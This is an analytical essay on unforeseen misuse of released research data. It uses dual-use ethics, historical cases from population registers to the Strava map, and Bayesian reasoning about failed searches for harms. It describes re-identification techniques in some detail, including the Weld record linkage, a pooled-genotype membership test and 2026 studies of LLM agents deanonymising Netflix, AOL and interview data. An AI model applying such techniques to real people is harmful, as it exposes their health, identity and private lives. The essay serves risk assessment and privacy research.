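# Unforeseen misuse of scientific data, and how researchers should weigh it before release

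## What does it mean to misuse scientific data?

Researchers in many sciences now publish the data behind their work so that others can check the results and use the data to answer new questions. Most of this reuse is harmless or helpful. Occasionally someone uses published data to do harm, sometimes in ways that the people who published it never imagined.

Suppose a researcher has collected hourly electricity readings from four thousand homes, without names or addresses, to help engineers plan the power grid. Before uploading the dataset, she spends an afternoon trying to think of ways somebody could use it to hurt people, and she finds none. How much weight her search deserves depends partly on what kinds of harm she was looking for.

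Research is dual use if people can use it both for good and for serious harm. The older form of the idea contrasted civilian and military uses, with nuclear physics as the standard example. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) gives examples closer to the electricity readings. Contact tracing tools served public health during the COVID-19 pandemic but raised worries about long-term surveillance, and behavioural research that helps a health campaign can also help people manipulate public opinion.

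Misuse of scientific data is use by someone other than its makers that causes wrongful harm, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Writers on dual use often define it more narrowly. The ethicist Louise Bezuidenhout, for example, was concerned with a third party with "malicious ends" (Bezuidenhout (2011), in *Data Sharing and Dual-Use Issues*). Irene Pasquetto and three colleagues defined it more broadly, identifying seven forms of misuse that range from privacy violations to analytical errors, according to the University of Arizona's *Navigating the Risks of Open Research Data* (2024). One of their cases shows why the definition shouldn't require malice. Someone turned NASA's wildfire data into a map that went viral, and many people misread it and were confused about the scale of the fires, though possibly no one meant any harm. An analytical error that harms no one falls outside the definition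 used here and is a matter for peer reviewers.

Releasing data makes it available to people the researcher does not control, and she cannot take it back once they have copied it. In *Open data horror stories*, Boswarva (2017) described open data as "bulk, perpetual" and pointed out that its publisher has no practical way to notify everyone who holds a copy.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates data hazards, where specific details such as a weapon's blueprint are dangerous, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to cause harm. He also describes attention hazards, in which pointing out information that is already public makes it more dangerous. A researcher who publishes a list of the ways people could misuse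 her data may create an attention hazard.

### The dual-use problem

Almost any research could conceivably be misused, so dual use alone cannot be a reason to stop. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) sets out three conditions under which dual use becomes a moral quandary. Someone, such as a scientist, a journal editor or a government, faces a choice about a project or policy that is likely to create scientific knowledge or spread it more widely. People could use that knowledge in morally desirable and undesirable ways. The risk of misuse is serious enough that it is unclear whether the person may go ahead.

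The seriousness of a potential misuse depends on how bad it would be and how likely it is. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to start a project on a virus. The results have a probability of 0.5 of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a probability of 0.05 of helping terrorists to kill 100,000 people. The expected gain is 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500 lives, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 lives. The expected loss is larger because the attack, though a tenth as likely as the vaccine, would kill twenty times as many people as the vaccine would save. The project therefore has an expected net loss of 2,500 lives, while abandoning it has none, so by this calculation the scientist should not go ahead.

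If the scientist had never thought of the attack, her sum would have a single line and come out at plus 2,500. The omission would turn a refusal into an approval, and she could not tell from the remaining arithmetic that anything was missing. In a footnote, Douglas left open whether someone using the method should list all possible outcomes, the most likely ones or only the reasonably foreseeable ones.

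Douglas used the term "use assessment" for working out the likely uses of knowledge and judging partly on that basis whether to proceed. The electricity researcher did a small one that afternoon. Some scientists have denied that they owe anyone a use assessment. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, remarked that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and argue about it afterwards. A more careful defence is that nobody can predict how people will use knowledge, so the attempt is futile. Douglas replied that if there is a clear route from a finding to a weapon, and known groups want that weapon, misuse is more likely than it would be otherwise, so it would be odd to say that this information has no predictive value. His reply seems right, but it helps most with misuses that somebody can already describe, and the electricity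 researcher knows of no such route or group.

### Why data differs from a published finding

Douglas traced the uncertainty to scientists not knowing in advance what a project will find, and not knowing how others will use the findings. He thought the uncertainty about findings mostly disappears when the decision is only whether to spread existing knowledge. This is reasonable for a journal article, since an editor can read and consider its claims. But the uncertainty returns with a dataset, which may contain answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

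*Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Bezuidenhout and Morrison, 2016) uses the term "pre-analysis data" for data that researchers have ordered and standardised but not yet interpreted. Open-data policies treat such data as a source of new knowledge, especially when someone combines it with other data, and advocates of open data value it for this reason. The same potential for new uses makes its misuses hard to list.

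One way to misuse a dataset is to combine it with other information. Household electricity readings may carry no names, but a neighbour's solar panels or a family's posts about a holiday might be enough to match a record to a house. Working out whose record it is after someone has removed the names is called re-identification. Information Today, a trade publication, published the sensible advice that researchers should ask at the end of a project how others might combine their dataset with further ones, and what patterns would then show. But researchers can only ask this about datasets they know of, and other people will keep publishing new ones after theirs is released.

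New methods can also reveal things in old material that nobody foresaw. In the 1990s Jeffrey Taubenberger and his team at the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology developed a way to sequence genetic material from badly degraded samples. As Bezuidenhout recounts, they went on to sequence the 1918 influenza virus using samples from victims whose bodies had lain in the Alaskan permafrost. These were human remains rather than data, and the purpose was legitimate, but nobody who buried the victims could have guessed what their bodies would reveal. The problem is worse for data because files can be copied. If a researcher withdraws a file after a new method appears, the method still works on the copies already in circulation.

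However, people must interpret data before they can use or misuse it. Bezuidenhout and Morrison stress that reuse requires equipment, expertise, practical know-how and a record of how the data was produced. These requirements are a real barrier to misuse in much laboratory science, but a weak one for household electricity readings, which anybody can open in a spreadsheet.

### Three things people mean by "unforeseen"

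If the readings do lead to harm and the researcher truthfully says she did not expect it, her statement could describe three different situations. The risk researcher Terje Aven divided surprising extreme events in much the same way in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015).

A researcher who releases household consumption readings may miss a harm that other people could have named. A police officer looking at the readings would soon point out that a home where consumption stays flat for a week is probably empty, which would help a burglar. Aven calls this an "unknown known", meaning something we don't know but others do. The remedy is to ask other people, preferably some who deal with crime, abuse or fraud for a living, since colleagues from the same field are likely to have the same gaps.

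The harm may also be one that nobody could have named when the data were released. For example, ten years later someone might invent a method for detecting early signs of an illness in the daily rhythm of a household's electricity use, and an insurer might quietly apply it to the old file. This is an "unknown unknown", an expression that engineers knew in the 1950s and that the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002 (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). Consulting more people does not help with such harms, but measures that limit damage of any kind might. These include publishing daily totals instead of hourly readings, and controlled access (giving data only to approved users under conditions).

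A researcher may also have thought of the harm and dismissed it. Perhaps she wondered whether anyone could match the readings to addresses and decided that nobody would bother. People tend to call such a harm unforeseen afterwards, but she did foresee it and misjudged how likely it was. The remedy is to write down the estimate and the reasons for it, have someone with no stake in publication check it, and review it when circumstances change. Weighing a harm and going ahead is different from dismissing it. In 2001 scientists in Australia, trying to develop a vaccine that would make rodents infertile, unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Bezuidenhout reports that they recognised a remote possibility that others could adapt the work for a weapon, took advice from several boards, and published.

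Not everyone accepts such a broad grouping. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, wanted to reserve the term "black swan", the popular name for an extreme surprise, for unknown unknowns, and argued that the wider usage was counterproductive in managing risk. Under the wider usage, a company or researcher could excuse an ignored warning by classing it with harms that nobody could have known about. Distinguishing between the situations addresses most of that worry. But a missed harm and an unknowable one look the same to the person deciding, because she is aware of neither, and she can only begin to tell them apart by asking others.

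### Two duties that pull against each other

The researcher could keep the readings to herself to prevent misuse, but she also has a duty to share them. Bezuidenhout and Morrison quote two kinds of statement that scientists see when they apply for grants. In one, the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, asks applicants to confirm that they have considered whether their work could produce outcomes that others might misuse to cause harm. The other requires researchers to make their data as available as possible, with as few restrictions as possible.

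Concern about misuse and the duty to share data have separate histories. Concern about misuse in the life sciences grew after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. In 2003 the editors of 23 journals proposed an extra review for potentially harmful papers, though by 2016, according to Bezuidenhout and Morrison, no journal had rejected one on security grounds. The duty to share owes much to the Human Genome Project, whose publicly funded laboratories agreed to post each stretch of sequence longer than 1,000 base pairs within 24 hours of producing it. That schedule leaves little time to consider misuse. Later agreements extended early release to other large biological and medical datasets, and scientists began to ask how to share data rather than whether to.

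Bezuidenhout and Morrison think the obvious compromise of sharing everything unless there is a compelling reason not to is harder than it sounds, partly because dual-use rules and open-data rules concern different objects. People who write about dual use mostly have finished, peer-reviewed articles in mind, while open-data policies are written for pre-analysis data, and the two groups rarely engage with each other. Funders can therefore press for the release of a raw dataset with a dangerous use that the people worried about misuse have hardly noticed.

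They suggest that scientists attend to "micro-movements", the many small transfers of data in a working day. For each one, the scientist should ask where the data comes from, where it is going, and whether its destination has structures that protect it and limit harm. These are good questions about a file sent to a colleague, but they are much harder to answer for a public repository, where anyone can get the data.

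OpenAIRE's *Should my research data be open* quotes the European Commission's research-funding principle that data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Under this principle, researchers need a reason to close data, and they can't cite a harm that nobody has identified. A researcher who has found no possible misuse would therefore release the data.

ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, gives the US government's 2012 definition of "dual use research of concern". It covers life sciences research that, "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The definition is wider than it first appears, because experts have to expect the research to yield the knowledge, but the misuse need only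 be possible. It still leaves out misuse that nobody has foreseen, since someone must think of a misuse to see that it is possible.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated" and defined it. An outcome is reasonably anticipated if people with relevant scientific expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes anything they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy in July 2026 and prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in certain ways. It defines "has the potential" in almost the same words.

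The 2024 wording can still cover a harm that somebody has named and thinks unlikely, because it excludes highly unlikely research results, not highly unlikely uses of those results. But it can miss harms that nobody could yet have known about, since it relies on "current understanding." It can also miss a foreseeable harm when the person who would have spotted it is not among those assessing the research. The drafters of the 2024 policy acknowledged generally that "No policy or set of guidelines can anticipate every possible situation." A letter in *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also complains that concentrating on research "of concern" has led people to neglect less immediate misuses.

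The electricity readings fall outside these definitions because they have nothing to do with biology. A research ethics committee might well review the study, because it involves people's homes. But Douglas observed in 2014 that such committees generally have no instructions to consider how others might misuse the resulting knowledge, and concentrate on how the researchers do the work.

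## Has data been misused in ways its makers did not foresee?

An ethics committee is unlikely to look for misuse for the electricity researcher, but she can look at what has happened to other people's work. Historians, privacy researchers and journalists have documented cases in which seemingly harmless knowledge or data had a harmful use its makers had not thought of. In most of these cases, someone outside the project could have identified the harm beforehand, so asking outsiders would have helped.

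The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy is the usual example of misplaced confidence. In 1940 he wrote that nobody had yet found "any warlike purpose" for number theory or relativity, and thought it "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". He admitted that ballistics and aerodynamics served war, but he found them ugly and dull and did not count them as real mathematics.

Hardy's claim about relativity was already nearly wrong when he made it. At the end of 1938, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used Einstein's relation between mass and energy to estimate how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government in a secret memorandum that a uranium bomb was possible. Hardy could not have known about the memorandum, but some physicists could have corrected him. The example is weaker than people sometimes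 suggest, because relativity explains where the bomb's energy comes from but was much less useful in building it.

Number theory took longer to find a military use. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. A mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found an equivalent method in 1973, but the agency kept it secret. This kind of encryption has obvious military uses, but probably nobody could have predicted it in 1940. It therefore comes as close as any case here to a use that no consultation would have uncovered.

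It is doubtful that that use was mainly harmful. The same mathematics protects bank payments and medical records, and Hardy had expected number theory to do no practical good either. A mathematician who withheld theorems in 1940 for fear of misuse would have withheld those benefits too. Hardy himself remarked in the same book that nobody had foreseen the uses physicists would find for matrices and groups.

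### Population registers under occupation

Records about people have led to far worse harm than the theorems Hardy was writing about, and much sooner. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reviewed ten documented cases in which officials used population data for serious human rights abuses, or tried to build systems that would probably have been used for them. Six of the ten cases are from the Holocaust.

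The hopes behind the Dutch population register are well documented. H. W. Methorst, the director-general of the national statistics bureau, reported in 1938 that the new register would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and help social research. In 1936 he and his colleague J. L. Lentz had looked forward to files so complete that they would amount to "a paper human who represents the natural human", a line that Liam Cole Young quotes in his work on administration and the Nazi census. According to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, Methorst also wanted to use statistics to plan and improve the population, a common ambition at the time.

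Germany invaded in May 1940. By early 1941 Lentz, who had succeeded Methorst as head of the registration office, had adapted the system to produce special registers of Jews and Gypsies. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the authorities find people and deport them to the death camps. Seltzer and Anderson give the death rate among Dutch Jews as 73 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

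The comparison between countries is weak evidence about the register, because the countries also differed in how the Germans governed them and in how easily people could hide or escape. Seltzer and Anderson make a better comparison within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. They think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registering. This is not conclusive either, because people who had already fled the Nazis once may have been more willing to hide.

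Methorst was writing for an independent country and may never have imagined a foreign occupier controlling his files. But other people could have foreseen the danger. By 1938 the persecution of Jews in Germany was public knowledge, and there were older precedents. In the 1830s agents of the US War Department took censuses of the Choctaw, the Creek and the Eastern Cherokee in connection with their forced removal from their lands. The case also does not fit neatly with a definition of misuse as something done by people other than the makers, since Lentz had helped to build the system he later adapted while working for a different government.

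Data can be used to harm people even if it contains no names. The US Census Bureau released its first special tables on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It later gave the military counts of Japanese Americans in small districts and maps showing how many lived on each city block, which helped the army remove and intern them. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning statistics that contain no individual records but cover areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground.

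Researchers also cannot easily predict which column in a table will be used to persecute people. It is usually race, religion, birthplace or mother tongue, but persecutors have sometimes targeted people for living in cities, having an advanced education or being able to read, and leaving religion out of the data would not have protected them.

### Records with the names taken out

Researchers who share data about people usually begin by removing names. In the late 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, removed names and addresses from records of the employees' medical visits, diagnoses and procedures before giving the records to researchers. It left in ZIP codes, birth dates and sex because researchers might need them.

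*Understanding and managing informational risk*, in Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes what Latanya Sweeney did with these records as a graduate student. She paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. The roll listed names alongside the same three facts. Six people on it shared Weld's birthday, three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney found the matching medical record and mailed the governor a copy.

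The match was correct, but the voter roll alone could not prove it, because an unregistered resident might have shared all three facts with Weld. Sweeney later estimated that the same three facts are enough to single out about 87 per cent of the US population. The commission seems to have believed that a record without a name or address could not identify anyone. Anyone who had worked with an electoral roll could have corrected that belief, so others could have foreseen the harm that the commission missed.

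Geneticists made a subtler mistake with pooled results. Studies that look for the genetic causes of a disease compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of points in the genome and report how common each variant is in each group. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and others posted these figures openly because they were averages over hundreds or thousands of people. In August 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed in *PLoS Genetics* that someone who already had a person's genetic profile could use such figures to work out whether that person was in the group.

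Their method compares the person with the study group and with the general population at each point. Write Y for the person's own value (0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many copies of the variant they carry), P for the frequency in the population and M for the frequency in the study group. The quantity of interest is

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

which is positive when the person is closer to the study group than to the population. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.300 in the population and 0.302 in the group, and the person carries two copies. Then D is 0.700 − 0.698, or 0.002. One such figure is worthless, because chance alone could produce it. But everyone in the study pulls the group's averages very slightly towards their own values, and over hundreds of thousands of points these tiny pulls add up to a clear signal. If the group consists of patients, the answer reveals a diagnosis.

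Homer and his colleagues were mainly interested in forensics, such as telling whether a suspect's DNA is present in a mixture from many people. NIH quickly took the pooled figures off its public website and gave them only to approved researchers. In 2018 it made them public again for most studies because it judged the risk to participants to be low. A few statisticians could probably have spotted the problem earlier, since the data needed for the attack came from the same laboratory chips that produced the pooled results. But hardly anyone doubted that an average over a thousand people was safe.

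### Where people go

In November 2017 the fitness company Strava, whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map that combined about a billion activities, with brighter lines where more people had exercised. The map carried no names, and Strava had left out activities that users had marked as private. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that the map revealed military sites. In parts of Syria and Afghanistan, where few local people used the app, the lines traced the paths that soldiers jogged around their bases. That August the US Department of Defense banned its personnel from using location features on their devices in operational areas.

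Strava took reasonable precautions to protect individuals, but the map exposed places and a group's habits, which removing names cannot hide. A soldier or military analyst would have seen the problem quickly if the company had asked one. There seems to be no public report of an attack that relied on the map.

New York City had made a similar mistake with taxi records, which can look like data about cars rather than people. In response to a freedom of information request, it released the times, places and fares of every taxi ride in 2013. Anthony Tockar picked out the rides that began at a strip club between midnight and six in the morning, and their destinations gave him a list of addresses where some of the customers probably lived. Salganik points out that the same search would work for a medical clinic or a place of worship. A researcher could make the same mistake with the household electricity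 file by thinking of it as data about the grid.

### A model turned to the opposite purpose

Researchers at an American drug-discovery company spent years building computer models that predict whether a molecule will be toxic, so that chemists can avoid harmful drugs. In 2022 they reported that they had overlooked how such models could be misused. After an international security conference invited them to speak on the subject, they used their own model to look for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had proposed a large number that it predicted to be lethal, including a known nerve agent.

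*When All Research Is Dual Use*, an essay by Sam Weiss Evans in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2022), quotes the scientists as writing, "The thought had never previously struck us," and "We were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade." The thought had not struck them even though they had worked on nerve toxins and Ebola. They explained that scientists in their field have no training in considering misuse.

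The group made none of the molecules, and a list of predictions is far from a weapon. But the conference organisers had evidently already thought of the misuse, since that was why they sent the invitation. The researchers learned of it only by luck, from people in another profession, after the models had existed for years.

### Old files and new methods

The dangers described so far existed at release, whether or not anyone had noticed them. A dataset can also become more dangerous after release without changing.

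In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 members, for a competition to improve its recommendations. It had removed names and altered some of the ratings. Two weeks later the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a member's ratings could find that member's record and see the rest of their ratings. That year the internet company AOL also released the search histories of more than half a million users under pseudonyms, and reporters from the *New York Times* identified one woman from her searches.

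Twenty years on, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, returned to both files with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can run code or search the web. For the Netflix test, they drew 1,000 members at random, took a few ratings from each, and blurred the scores and dates to imitate what an acquaintance might remember imperfectly. The agent had to find the member's full record. With two ratings, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time and one using Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time, against 56 to 60 per cent for the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed by hand. With four ratings, GPT-5 reached 94.8 per cent and Claude 4.5 reached 97.3, against 90.5 to 91.8 for the older method. With eight, every method scored above 97 per cent.

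Accuracy therefore improved only slightly, except that GPT-5 did much better when it had very little information. The bigger change is that less skill is required, because the agents worked from general instructions in ordinary English and nobody had to invent an algorithm.

The AOL test was more open-ended. Ko and colleagues threw out histories in which people had searched for their own names. From the rest they chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent that could search the web. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The success rate would not necessarily hold for the whole file, because they had picked histories that looked promising. Still, the best-known account from 2006 identified only one person, and naming someone also links them to their searches about illness, debt or family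 trouble.

In 2006 a careful person at AOL could have foreseen the general danger, since Sweeney had already matched records in much the same way. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that a cheap program would do the detective work. Someone who thought of the attack but decided it would take too much effort might have been right for some years. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about people who write online under pseudonyms. Language models pick up the same clues as a skilled investigator, but searching the web for one person's identity cost the team only one to four dollars.

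Newer releases face this danger from the first day. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some details. A day later, Tianshi Li told the company in writing that the redactions did not work. Li (2026) reports in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work, and that a language model with web search found the publication for six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

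Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". On this account, the company had foreseen the possibility of harm and accepted it. Li doubts that the participants saw it that way. The script for the general workforce interviews stated that what people shared would not be "personally attributed to you". Perhaps the company foresaw the harm but some of the participants, who were the ones exposed, did not.

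Two other teams tried to identify people from the same set of interviews. Lermen and colleagues named 11 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, and judged nine of the names correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested all 1,250 interviews and accepted 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. These counts do not show a trend, because each team chose different interviews and used its own rule for accepting a match, and the dataset contains no true names to check the matches against.

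Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit. The five best systems named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of them. Among 143 interviews that at least one system had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named the person in 42 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, in 95 per cent. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new, so some of the gap probably reflects size rather than progress. People who introduce themselves on Reddit are also easier to find than most, so the figures do not apply to the general public.

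Standard software for masking names helped very little. After Wen and Li applied it, at least one system could still identify the speaker in 85 per cent of the 143 interviews, because the combination of a job, a project and a span of years was enough.

The danger grows as new papers come out, as well as when models improve. Li came across one scientist whose main project still seemed to be under review at a journal. The search found closely related papers by many of the same authors, but not the paper itself. Li did not count this as a success, but thought somebody could probably identify the scientist, especially once the paper was published.

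### What the cases can and cannot establish

These cases show that data can be misused even when its makers meant well and saw no danger in it. We know about them because the data was misused, so the electricity researcher can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Estimating a rate would require starting with a list of released datasets and tracking what happened to each one. Nobody seems to have done this.

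The nearest thing to a count of such misuse covers only one kind, attacks that identify people in released data. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had identified people, six of them involving health data. On average the attackers identified 26 per cent of the records, but this estimate is very uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 48 per cent) and many of the attacks were on small files. In 12 of the 14, the publisher had not followed an existing standard for removing identifying details. The Massachusetts records would have failed the later US standard, which does not allow full birth dates or five-digit ZIP codes. In the one attack on health data that did meet a standard, the researchers identified two people out of 15,000.

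El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, disclosed that all of them do consulting work on de-identification and that El Emam founded Privacy Analytics. Their figures are still useful, as is their discussion of what the figures leave out. Attackers tend to avoid well-protected data, and researchers whose attacks fail may be unable to publish the result. Both would make the published success rate too high. On the other hand, people who succeed for a bad reason have a strong motive to keep quiet. The paper mentions an anecdote about a banker who compared loan applications with a cancer registry to find out which borrowers were ill. Researchers demonstrating or testing a risk carried out 11 of the 14 attacks, but because they are also the people likely to publish, this is very weak evidence about who carries out attacks in general.

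They also calculated how many unpublished attacks it would take to change the average success rate significantly. Twenty-three with a success rate of 10 per cent would lower it, and 65 with a rate of 30 per cent would raise it. They thought it plausible that there were that many unpublished attacks.

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, argued that the small number of known re-identification cases was a reason to share more health data. They searched more than 10,000 US publications over five years for words such as "re-identification" and found 186 relevant stories. Only 23 were about an actual case, and none of those involved health data. Because journalists were clearly interested in the subject, the team inferred that they would have covered more cases if more had been publicly known.

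That is a fair inference about publicly known re-identification, but it is much weaker evidence about misuse in general. Stories about soldiers' jogging routes or a burglar who had studied electricity readings might never use the word "re-identification". The search also could not find harms that the victims never noticed. If an insurer quietly raised somebody's premium because of a pattern in an old file, the customer would see only a higher price. Governments can also keep misuse hidden for a long time. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that the US Census Bureau had handed over the names of individual Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In 2007 they reported documents showing that it had done so in 1943.

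More recent reviewers have also struggled to find cases. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, found so few described attempts to reidentify patient data that they had to include attacks on other kinds of data. They also cite a count of 30 successful attacks of all kinds published between 2011 and 2016. An archive that gives data only to approved users can at least count the breaches it learns of, as NIH does, but nobody can do the same for a file that anyone can download.

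The known cases of misuse give only a minimum, and no one has a good estimate of the share that comes to light. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have released a million datasets and that 50 misuses are known, a rate of one in 20,000. If only one misuse in a hundred comes to light, there have really been 5,000, and the true rate is one in 200.

Most of these cases are demonstrations. Sweeney, Homer, Ruser and the drug-discovery group all showed that somebody could do harm, but as far as anyone knows, nobody then used their discoveries to do it. The Netflix release led to a lawsuit, which a lesbian woman who had not come out joined because she feared exposure. Only the population registers contributed to harm that everyone would call catastrophic, and there a state had taken control of the data. Counting all of these as equal instances of misuse would therefore overestimate how often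 people get hurt, though counting only proven injuries would ignore several good warnings.

Evans argues that new security concerns are most likely to arise in the areas of science that get the least security attention. Film ratings, fitness maps and health insurance files all seem to fit. But they would fit even if he were wrong, because this section includes only unforeseen harms, and somebody has probably foreseen the harms in closely watched fields.

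Known misuse is rare compared with the amount of data researchers release, but the true figure is higher by an unknown amount. The risk also varies widely between datasets. Most describe things like soil samples or distant stars, so an average over all of them would make detailed records of people's lives look safer than they are. Severity matters as well as frequency, because misuse of a single register can do more damage than thousands of minor leaks. The electricity researcher would learn more from what happened to datasets like hers, which contain long series of readings from individual homes, but there are far fewer of those and nobody has followed them up either.

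## How much does it prove that no one can think of a misuse?

The electricity researcher can learn little from what became of files like hers, but she did spend an afternoon looking for misuses and found none. This is some evidence that the file is safe. How strong it is depends on how likely she was to find a serious misuse if there was one, and one person searching for one afternoon may have had only a small chance.

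Scientists often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén points out that this is true only if it means that failing to find something is not enough on its own to make us confident that it doesn't exist. The failure is still some evidence. Someone who has never seen a pink elephant has a weak reason to think there are none, because they would have been a little more likely to see one if pink elephants existed. How confident they should be also depends on how likely the thing was to exist before anyone looked, and on how good the search was. Dellsén was writing about undiscovered rivals to scientific theories, but the same reasoning applies to misuses.

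### What a failed search is worth

Suppose that, before she looked for misuses, the researcher put the chance that her file could be seriously misused at 10 per cent (an invented figure). Of a thousand files like hers, 100 could be seriously misused and 900 could not.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 data files each have one serious misuse. A casual search might find a serious misuse 20 per cent of the time when one exists. It would find 20 of the 100 misuses and nothing in the other 980 files. Eighty of those 980 files would still have a misuse, so the chance that a file has one after a casual search finds nothing is about 8.2 per cent. A thorough search that finds a serious misuse 90 per cent of the time would find 90 and leave 910 files, ten of which have a misuse, so the chance would be about 1.1 per cent.

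In general, if p is the chance of a serious misuse before the search and d is the detection probability, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a failed search as

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The last term, 1 − p, stands for the files with no serious misuse, which always pass because there is nothing to find. A failed search can therefore never make a misuse more likely. If d is zero, files with a serious misuse always pass too, so the researcher learns nothing. The calculation is simpler with odds, because she only has to multiply the odds of a misuse by 1 − d. Odds of 1 to 9 become 0.8 to 9 after the casual search and 0.1 to 9 after the thorough one.

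In both cases she could truthfully write "we looked for possible misuses and found none" in the documentation. A reader who doesn't know how she searched can't tell whether the risk has fallen by a fifth or by nine-tenths.

### Why searching again can stop helping

Ten failed casual searches would bring the probability of a misuse down to 1.2 per cent if each had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it. But one researcher's searches are rarely independent, because she brings the same knowledge to each one and tends to look in the same places.

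Suppose that, if a serious misuse exists, there is an even chance that her methods cannot find it, perhaps because it relies on a kind of fraud she has never heard of or a technique nobody has invented yet. If her methods can find it, each search has a 40 per cent chance of doing so, so her first search still has a 20 per cent chance overall. The table compares her with someone whose searches really are independent.

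| Failed searches | Chance of a serious misuse, if searches are independent | Chance of a serious misuse, if half are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 5.3% |

The chance never falls below about 5.3 per cent, however many times she searches. Half of her original 10 per cent was for misuses she could not find, and failed searches cannot rule those out, so the limit is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90). After ten failures, nearly all the remaining risk comes from those misuses, and an eleventh search would barely lower the chance.

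Asking a colleague helps only if the colleague would find things she missed. Suppose someone in her department, working alone, would find a serious misuse 20 per cent of the time, but would find only 5 per cent of those she had overlooked, because he has read the same papers and knows the same people. If he finds nothing, the chance of a misuse falls from 8.2 to 7.8 per cent. If she instead asked a detective who would find 60 per cent of the misuses she had overlooked, and the detective found nothing, the chance would fall to 3.4 per cent.

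People who search for wreckage at sea make the same calculation. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and searches that year and the next failed to find the wreck. French accident investigators then asked a group of analysts to estimate where it lay, given where people had already looked. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts multiplied the probability of each possible location by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there.

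One of those searches had used ships to listen for the acoustic beacons attached to the two flight recorders. The team estimated from earlier crashes that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving, and they gave the sensors at most a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon nearby. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they were so close together that both would survive or both would fail, the chance fell to 0.72. The team gave more weight to the second possibility and settled on 0.77.

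Even 0.77 was probably far too high. The listening ships had thoroughly covered the area where the wreck lay, and both beacons had apparently failed. The analysts had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither worked, and the wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas. The 2011 search found it after a week. Two colleagues with the same training are a bit like two beacons in the same part of an aircraft, because whatever makes one fail will probably make the other fail too.

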